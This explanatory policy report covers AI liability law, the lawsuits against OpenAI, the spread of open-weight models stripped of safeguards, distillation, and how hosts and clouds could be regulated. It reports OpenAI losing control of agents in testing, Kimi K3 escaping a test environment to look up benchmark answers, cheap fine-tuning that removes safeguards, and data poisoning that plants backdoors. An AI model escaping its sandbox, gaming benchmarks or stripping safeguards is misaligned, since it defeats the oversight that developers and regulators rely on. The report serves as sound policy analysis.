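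A $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but if the developer is certain to pay it for skipping the precaution, it deters more than its size suggests. In the example, the precaution prevents the accident in only 0.8% of cases, so $1 billion in damages gives the developer an $8 million incentive to take it. A certain $1 million fine creates the same incentive as $125 million in damages after an accident, and a $3 million fine creates the same incentive as $375 million. Both amounts of damages are less than the $625 million needed to justify the precaution, so a company thinking only about money would pay the fine, unless the state could charge it with several violations.

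The fine also has to be nearly certain, so officials must learn about the violation. Both laws therefore require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California. In New York, these incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The reports are exempt from New York's public-records law, so customers may not learn enough from them to take their business elsewhere.

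New York is preparing to enforce the act. Its attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, as EconoTimes reported.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

So far, American authorities have mostly relied on older consumer-protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. The main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints describe chatbots encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

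Texas followed on October 23, suing Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon's attorney general announced a $2.035 billion action against OpenAI on November 17 (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Private plaintiffs have also filed more than a dozen cases.

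These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. It points to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for teenagers, and says it wants policies that cover the whole industry. The sums involved can be large enough to worry even a rich company. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

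On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the Hugging Face intrusion under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that he is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with any profits from the alleged practices. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each misled customer as one violation, 400,000 customers would bring the penalty to $1 billion for each defendant.

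Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Such an order doesn't depend on how much money the company has, but it does require somebody who can carry it out. Some of the October suits go further and ask courts to restrict work on self-improving AI unless its developer can show that it is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

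During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* still accuses the company of stonewalling, alleging that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been transparent and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

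The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating too. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each 50-page subpoena, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The commission then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic had warned of significant costs and possible changes to the design of its models. An investigation can therefore affect a company's plans before anyone has proved a violation.

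All this shows that authorities can reach a named company with offices, executives and investors, but it is weaker evidence that the threat of a lawsuit makes such a company careful. OpenAI was rich, famous and easy to find in July, and it still ran dangerous tests in an environment that had already shown signs of weakness. One failure doesn't prove that liability has no effect, since nobody can count any accidents it prevented. But OpenAI began tightening its controls before California sued, so the lawsuit did not prompt those changes.

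### Proving that a model caused the harm

A victim who knows who made a model still has to link the model to the harm. Hugging Face could not do this until OpenAI came forward. A court can demand a hosted provider's records, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home can delete the only record of their requests.

The victim must then show that the model made a difference. Suppose that 2 in 100 people who attempt a certain cyberattack succeed without a model, and 3 in 100 succeed with one. Of every three successful attackers who used the model, two would have succeeded anyway. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and in each of these cases the chance that the model made the difference is only one in three. Without better evidence, the developer would win all three cases even though its model caused a third of the damage.

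Deaths by suicide raise a similar difficulty. A family may have every message between the victim and a chatbot and still have to show that the conversation, rather than an illness or something else in the person's life, led to the death. Consumer-protection law appeals to states partly because they can usually win penalties by proving that a company misled the public, without proving what caused each injury.

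Victims may have to work out which of the companies that trained, fine-tuned and deployed the model was at fault. Models often give different answers to the same request, so an expert's failure to reproduce a harmful answer doesn't prove that the model never gave it. The provider may also have replaced the version of the model that gave the answer by the time the case reaches court.

These obstacles reduce p even for a developer that everyone can identify. If the rich developer in the example expected to lose only half the cases against it, p would be 0.5, and the precaution would save it $4 million but cost $5 million.

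The new Product Liability Directive lowers some of the obstacles. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can rebut these presumptions. A claimant normally has three years to sue, and the period doesn't begin until they know, or should know, whom to sue. But the right to compensation generally ends after ten years, even if the claimant never finds out.

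A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some that the product rules don't cover, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the October 2026 podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

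## Cheap copies and models with no answerable developer

Registration, permission, vetted access and penalties all apply to the company that made a model. Once that company publishes the weights, other people can alter and republish them. Rivals can also distil a model whose weights stay private. How much this weakens a trusted-provider regime depends largely on how good the freely available models are and whether the original developer's safety measures survive in the copies.

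### What each step costs

Training is still the expensive step. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so training a model at that threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this costs about $140 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The same calculation gives about $14 million at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

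Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run those steps. At $50, the fine-tuning would be nearly three million times cheaper than the training run above. The cost would rise with the size of the model, and the researchers are unsure how hard it is for an attacker to get suitable training data.

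The cost of running a model depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives prices for models attacking a simulated company network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The $1.19 run also achieved less. For a fairer comparison, AISI looked at tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, so running the weights on one's own machines would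 cost a different amount.

Harder tasks cost more. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

Copying an open-weight model takes time and disk space but hardly any money. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At four bits per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about 33 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download at the same speed.

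Anyone who downloads an already altered copy therefore pays for little except running it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI gave open and closed models the same hacking tests, then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well as each open one. On 70 short tasks, some suited to novices and some to experts, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. A harder test used a simulated network and required a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer tests of that kind.

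The most recent estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the best open-weight model's score on a broad index. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

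Estimates like these differ partly because they are made on different days. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, Raschka's gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. A figure from release day makes open models look closer than they are on average.

The size of the lag also depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, but its cybersecurity index gives 6 to 7 months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But when the American and British testing institutes evaluated it together, they found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, as reported in The Decoder's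 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can deliberately train for them, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model will do on something new.

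All these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview months before the public had anything similar, so their head start over people using open models was longer than a comparison of public releases suggests. AISI's method slightly overstates the lead of closed models, because AISI did not tune its setup to get the best out of the open ones.

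In July, AISI would not predict whether open models, which anyone can download, could match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, largely answered that question. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that open models had become more capable, while the gap between them and closed models had broadly held.

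Mythos 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department restricted on June 12. Less than five months later, anyone in the world could download a model that did about as well on these tests, so keeping Mythos 5 in an approved channel gave defenders that much time.

### Counting the altered copies

The most detailed recent count of models without safeguards is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published by the research firm 10a Labs in September 2026. The firm wanted to know who removes the safeguards from open-weight models, who distributes the modified models, and what people build with them. It studied models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

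The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, with equivalents in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for this work. This produced 17,727 candidate pages. They then had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, sort each page into one of five categories:

| Category | Pages |
|---|---|
| Models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed | 3,471 |
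| Redistributions, which compress or repackage such models | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

GPT-5 labeled the pages in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample of its labels by hand. 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not measure how many labels were right or how many relevant models the search missed. If one label in ten were wrong, only about 3,120 of the 3,471 models labeled as stripped would be correctly labeled, and any models the search missed would add to that number. The study also counted pages rather than distinct sets of weights, and it left out private collections and other model hosts. Its totals give a rough indication of scale.

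Removing safeguards is mostly a scattered activity. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published a model stripped of its safeguards, and 61% of them had published only one. The pace rose after a program that automated the work appeared in November 2025. Accounts had published about 89 stripped models a month over the preceding 22 months, and they averaged about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. In that later period, the number of accounts grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The program mainly reduced the skill required, since people no longer needed to understand how a model works inside.

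Redistribution is much more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, but three of them published 52% of the copies. Redistributors are mostly different people from the producers, only 24% of whom also redistributed. Some redistributors take requests from users, and one of the three largest had about 3,000 public discussions in its request system.

Repackaging models is also a normal service. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025, describes a layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt developers' models for users. It attributes about a third of downloads of recent models to publishers with no affiliation. One of the three large redistributors in the 10a Labs study had uploaded more than 26,000 models, of which only 6% had no safeguards. An account like that seems to be converting whatever is popular rather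 than trying to supply criminals.

The number of stripped models is also a poor measure of how dangerous they are. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a consumer graphics card. Kimi K3.1 Pro is several hundred times larger. One strong model that can hack into a company may do more harm than a thousand small models that will discuss anything.

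Looking for signs of use, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used or recommended a stripped model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, for instance because they were built for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest category, and most of them are probably for people who dislike being refused.

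#### Earlier counts

Two studies from 2025 had produced quite different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 11,598 models without safeguards, more than three times the 3,471 in the 10a Labs study, although Lin and Li's team had stopped counting earlier. Sokhansanj, whose study 10a Labs cites, profiled 8,608 such models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

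Most of the difference between Lin and colleagues' count and 10a Labs' count comes from what each included. Lin and colleagues' total includes compressed copies, merged models, and models that never had safeguards, such as an early release by the French company Mistral AI with more than 19 million downloads. 10a Labs counted only models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, and put copies in a separate category. Those models and the copies add up to 11,635, almost the same as Lin and colleagues' total, but this is a coincidence because the two studies covered different periods and used different definitions.

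The methods differed too. Lin and colleagues began with 1,218 models they had already labelled, mapped how other models and datasets derived from one another, and trained a program to infer which of the rest lacked safeguards. They then tested a random sample of 84 models labelled as lacking safeguards, and all 84 lacked them, so the true error rate is probably below about 4%. 10a Labs offers weaker evidence that its labels are right. Lin and colleagues also found that a third of the models had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms, where a search like 10a Labs' would not have found them.

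#### What removing three accounts would do

Dividing 8,164 redistributions by 3,471 stripped models gives about 2.4 copies of each. One producer's 192 models accounted for about 1,800 of these copies, more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged about two.

The three largest redistributors had published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, or 4,205 in total. If a host removed all of these copies, 3,959 would remain, and the average would fall from 2.4 to about 1.1 copies per stripped model. The host would have to act against only three accounts, whereas a campaign against producers would have to deal with more than a thousand.

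But the 1.1 is only what would be left on the first day, before anyone replaced the missing copies. Other redistributors could compress the same models again, and people who had downloaded the old copies could upload them elsewhere. One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data, and 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models are still in circulation.

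### Why the original developer can't recall them

10a Labs could trace about 95% of the altered models to their originals. Most descended from models by Meta, Google, Mistral AI or Alibaba, all of which courts and regulators can find. The existence of so many altered copies shows that naming a model's developer is not enough to control what others make from it.

Yet none of the four can make other people delete their copies. Even if all four took down their own pages, the redistributed versions would still work, because each contains the weights and runs without anything from the original developer.

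Laws written for large developers don't cover most of the people who altered the models, and few of those people would count as providers under Europe's main test. Naming Meta makes it more likely that Meta will pay for harm, but not that a pseudonymous modifier will. A victim may even recover less from Meta, because Meta can point out that somebody else removed the safeguards.

### Distillation as a second route

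A developer can avoid all this by keeping its weights private, but an imitator can still distil the model by training its own on answers from the hosted service. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful, because the imitator's model can learn how to reach a result as well as the result. To the provider, the imitator looks like a heavy customer, or like thousands of ordinary ones if it spreads the requests over many accounts.

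In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for this purpose (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Moonshot could be sanctioned or added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. The White House also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that it was banned from having. Moonshot had described K3 as still behind the strongest proprietary models, and it went ahead with its plan to publish the weights.

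People who follow the field closely disagree about how much distillation matters. Amodei thinks it can keep Chinese developers close behind American ones, but Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large AI companies and now works at OpenAI, doubted that it could account for K3's performance. Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion. Uren reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect of distillation is overstated, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

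K3's test results fit either account. The Decoder offered distillation as a possible reason why the model was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. This makes sense if Moonshot collected answers mainly on coding and general reasoning, or if American providers blocked dangerous answers. But Moonshot would have gotten the same pattern if it had simply put less effort into hacking. If the accusation about chips is true, better hardware could also explain K3's strengths.

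Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation gets harder. In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models and described its defences, which *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) summarises. The company stopped customers from editing conversation history, which can draw out the model's reasoning. It also built a system to detect bulk extraction and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%.

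These are Anthropic's own figures. The company put the detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes for every million innocent cases. It also asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, since imitators could otherwise move to whichever service was least protected. If most of them do, and distillation matters as much as Amodei believes, open models should fall further behind over the next few releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the same month as Anthropic's announcement, which was too early to show any effect.

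Moonshot's name mattered here because officials knew whom to accuse and threaten. Little has followed so far. According to Zhou, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. A proposed defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying or using models from Moonshot and other named Chinese companies. It would also cover derivative models, including distilled ones, so that a supplier could not avoid the ban by relabelling a model. If Congress passes the bill, it would protect the Pentagon from models it distrusts, but everyone else could still download them.

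### Precautions that copies inherit

The best argument for naming developers is that regulators could then influence what they do before release. Everyone who copies or alters a model starts from the weights its developer published. If the developer left a dangerous ability out of those weights, the copies start without it too, including those held by people nobody can identify. Influencing one developer in time could therefore make thousands of later copies less dangerous.

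Whether a precaution lasts depends on what kind it is. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the underlying knowledge, so anyone who removes the refusals can get at it. Removing refusals can't recover knowledge the model never acquired, so developers who want their precautions to last have tried removing dangerous material from the training data.

#### Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro

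Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that its release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot had reason to be careful because it was under pressure from Washington, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

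Unusually, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which makes it possible to see what they achieved. On its own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about one in ten of the successes K3.1 Pro would otherwise have had. Moonshot released the model with a gain of 47.7 percentage points over K3, a sixth less than the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts.

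The cuts were a real sacrifice for a company competing on ability, but they probably did little to hinder attackers. By Moonshot's own account, attackers could already get a better hacking model from DeepSeek. In December, AISI tested the released version, which included the cuts, and it still matched Mythos 5. The model refused none of the hacking tasks, so the testers did not have to get around any safeguards. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. AISI did not test the uncut version, so its results can't show whether the cuts made any difference on the simulated networks.

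This is probably because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that is very good at finding and fixing faults in code has most of what it needs to exploit them, even if it was never trained on a guide to doing so. Nobody would buy a coding model that had learned nothing about software flaws. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

#### How long precautions last

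Filtering has worked better in biology. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Kyle O'Brien and others filtered material on biological threats out of a model's training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model and substantially reduced its knowledge of the subject. The reduction lasted through thousands of steps of later training meant to restore that knowledge. The filter was crude and also removed many harmless documents.

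Other results are less encouraging. Researchers who tested filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss found that it did not work. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is most durable when it removes a whole scientific field, and much less durable when it targets narrow topics or general tendencies such as producing offensive text. O'Brien's model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web, so removing knowledge from a model protects less than it used to, although a model that knows the subject would presumably search better.

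Methods applied after training are weaker. One of them, "unlearning", is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse such techniques. Developers of these defences often report that their methods survive thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. According to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. This gap is a good reason for regulators not to accept a developer's own tests of its safeguards.

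Durability also affects whether a developer has reason to pay for a precaution. In the earlier example, a $5 million precaution was worth $8 million to a named developer with ample assets. If people who modify the model can quickly undo three-quarters of the precaution's effect, it is worth only $2 million, and the developer will skip it even when facing full liability. The precaution pays for itself only if at least five-eighths of its effect survives.

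Regulators could at least ask developers to test how durable their safeguards are by attacking their own models before release, as a hostile user would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this with hostile fine-tuning. The other models also came from well-known companies, so being identifiable had not been enough to make them publish such a test. A law could require such tests from any developer it can reach, but the benefit would shrink whenever a developer outside its reach released an equally capable model without the same precautions.

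## Responsibility of model hosts and cloud companies

Regulators who can't reach a model's developer may still be able to reach the companies that help distribute or run it. Model hosts store the files, cloud companies rent out the computers that run them, and other companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access. There are far fewer of these companies than people altering models, and most have offices, bank accounts and lawyers.

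### What each company can see and stop

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | The files, the uploader's account and, if users must log in, who downloads them | Uploads, downloads and misleading pages | Copies already downloaded, peer-to-peer sharing, other hosts |
| Cloud company | Who pays, which processors they rent and for how long | A customer's use of its machines | Privately owned computers, foreign clouds, customers who rent through somebody else |
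| Seller of access to open-weight models | The customer's account, requests and answers | Single requests or whole accounts | People who run the weights themselves or switch to a less careful seller |

A host knows a lot about the files it stores but almost nothing about what people do with them. It also cannot control peer-to-peer sharing, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no company holds a copy it could delete. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights peer-to-peer.

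Cloud companies have the most influence over the largest models. Just holding the 1.5 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in memory would take at least 19 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough. At $2 per chip an hour, these servers cost $48 an hour to rent but hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, so most people who want to run the model themselves will rent. The cloud company then knows who is paying, though it usually doesn't know what they are doing with the servers.

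This influence weakens as small models improve. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. He proposes building the checks into the chips, so that it would be possible to verify what they were running. Such chips might eventually reach private computers, but the checks would not cover chips people already own, and he acknowledges that the approach raises civil-liberties problems.

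Companies that sell access to open-weight models can monitor customers much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. If they also sell fine-tuning, they can inspect the training examples, although inspection has not always worked. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, spending less than $0.20.

Developers can put some pressure on companies that host their models by contract. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot presumably wants the revenue. A developer could use the same kind of clause to require monitoring, though a pseudonymous user would ignore it.

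### Rules at Hugging Face and Civitai

Anyone with an email address can open an account on Hugging Face. Companies can get a verified badge, but ordinary uploaders don't have to prove who they are. Uploaders can also "gate" a model. Users then have to log in and share their username and email address, and the uploader can approve them automatically or one at a time. Gating is optional, so someone who wants to spread a dangerous model can leave it open.

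Hugging Face bans malware and illegal content, scans files automatically and takes reports from users. It evidently doesn't remove a model just for lacking safeguards, since 10a Labs found thousands of models on the site that had been stripped of them.

Civitai, which mainly hosts models that generate images, is about as easy to join. It lets creators charge for early access, which restricts downloads to people who pay, whatever their purpose. Its rules are stricter than Hugging Face's in one area. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models made to imitate real people. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, so much of what Civitai removed was soon available from another large American host.

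The evidence on how consistently Hugging Face applies its own rules is mostly individual cases. It removed one of Audnai's altered copies of GLM-5.3 but left another up, and the fake OpenAI page reached the top of its trending list before an outside company reported it. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a dispute from July 2025, when Hugging Face declined to classify as a security issue a method Pillar Security had found for hiding malicious instructions in a file format used by 1.5 million model files. Fedasiuk concludes that Hugging Face was in effect leaving others to ensure the integrity of its models. One decision doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because Hugging Face does scan for other kinds of malicious file, but it does show that a host decides for itself what counts as a danger.

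The number of models makes thorough checking difficult. Gomes cites a figure of more than two million public models on Hugging Face in 2025. Spending ten minutes on each would take one person about 185 working years. Automatic scanning is much faster but flags many files. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models.

Scanning also can't find everything. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. The backdoor is in the weights, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

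### Why individual creators struggle with the rules

Many people who upload models are hobbyists, and a rule they can't follow won't make their models safer. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had built image-generating models for their own interest and shared them online. The participants, recruited through model hosts and social media (mainly the chat service Discord), included engineers, students, designers, a physiotherapist, and a hair designer who had made a model for Afro hair textures.

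The creators generally supported rules against explicit harm but had no clear way to verify that a model was safe. They had fine-tuned other people's models, often knowing little about the original training, and couldn't foresee everything users would do with the results. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility among the original developer, themselves and users. In practice they relied on their own judgement and on feedback from their audience.

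The hosts' tools for crediting sources didn't work quite as intended either. Creators used them partly to build a reputation and protect themselves. They also wanted legal ownership of their models and recognition for what they had added, which the rules did little to provide.

Their sense of responsibility came more from their communities than from written policy. Of the 19, twelve shared models in private Discord groups, and six of those shared them nowhere else. Rules at Hugging Face or Civitai therefore don't reach some of this sharing, and stricter rules could push more of it to Discord. But these groups also taught newcomers what was acceptable, so a move to Discord doesn't always mean less restraint.

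Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people who strip safeguards from language models for hacking probably have different motives. For ordinary creators, though, the study suggests that a host should supply a safety test along with the rule. The host could run the test automatically at upload and tell the creator what to fix.

### Which legal measures exist

The United States has mostly restricted what its own government may use. It has not restricted what the public may download.

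| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Required by law since December 2025 |
| Removing DeepSeek products from federal civilian systems | Ordered in July 2026 |
| State-level bans in Virginia, Texas and New York | In force |
| Wider federal procurement bans | Bills in Congress, not law at last report in October 2026 |
| Making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Reported in September 2026 as under consideration |
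| Adding DeepSeek and Moonshot to the Entity List | Considered, but not done by mid-October 2026 |
| Export licences for the most advanced closed weights | Introduced in January 2025 and rescinded by May |
| Identity checks and reporting by cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024, never took effect |

#### Export controls

The January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not apply to open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but could have published them worldwide without one. American export rules have long excluded most published technology and software, because a licence can't make published information secret again.

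*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places that a technology has to pass through and where a government can stop it. Advanced chips are a chokepoint because few companies make them. Weights that a developer still keeps private also qualify, as does a hosted service such as the one Anthropic had to restrict in June. A web page does not qualify if thousands of people have already downloaded the model from it.

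The Chinese government can stop Z.ai or Moonshot from uploading weights to a Chinese website, but the US government can't. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If imposed, these restrictions may limit the spread of the strongest open models more than any American measure has, though the reasons for them would probably be commercial and strategic rather than safety-related.

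The Entity List, Washington's main threat, restricts what Americans may send to a foreign company but not what they may download from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was on the list when it released its newest open-weight model. The listing may have made it harder for Zhipu to get American chips, but Americans could still download the model.

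Even this threat has been hard to carry out. By June 2026 a panel of government agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House official who would later accuse Moonshot of distillation, had also suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). Zhou reports that David Sacks has since suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

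#### Liability for hosting

Sharma reported in September that the administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Zhou's mid-October review of Washington's measures did not mention such an order.

If a host were liable for any harm done with any model on its site, it would have good reason to delete every model uploaded by people it didn't know, because it would bear the cost of the bad models but get little of the benefit from the good ones. A narrower rule could make the host liable only if it ignored a credible report or skipped basic checks.

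Fedasiuk prefers something closer to the narrow rule. He wants the Commerce Department to treat model hosts as part of the technology supply chain, which it can regulate under an existing executive order. The department would require automatic scanning and records of where models came from. Congress would separately decide how to divide liability between hosts and developers. He compares that question to the long argument over Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

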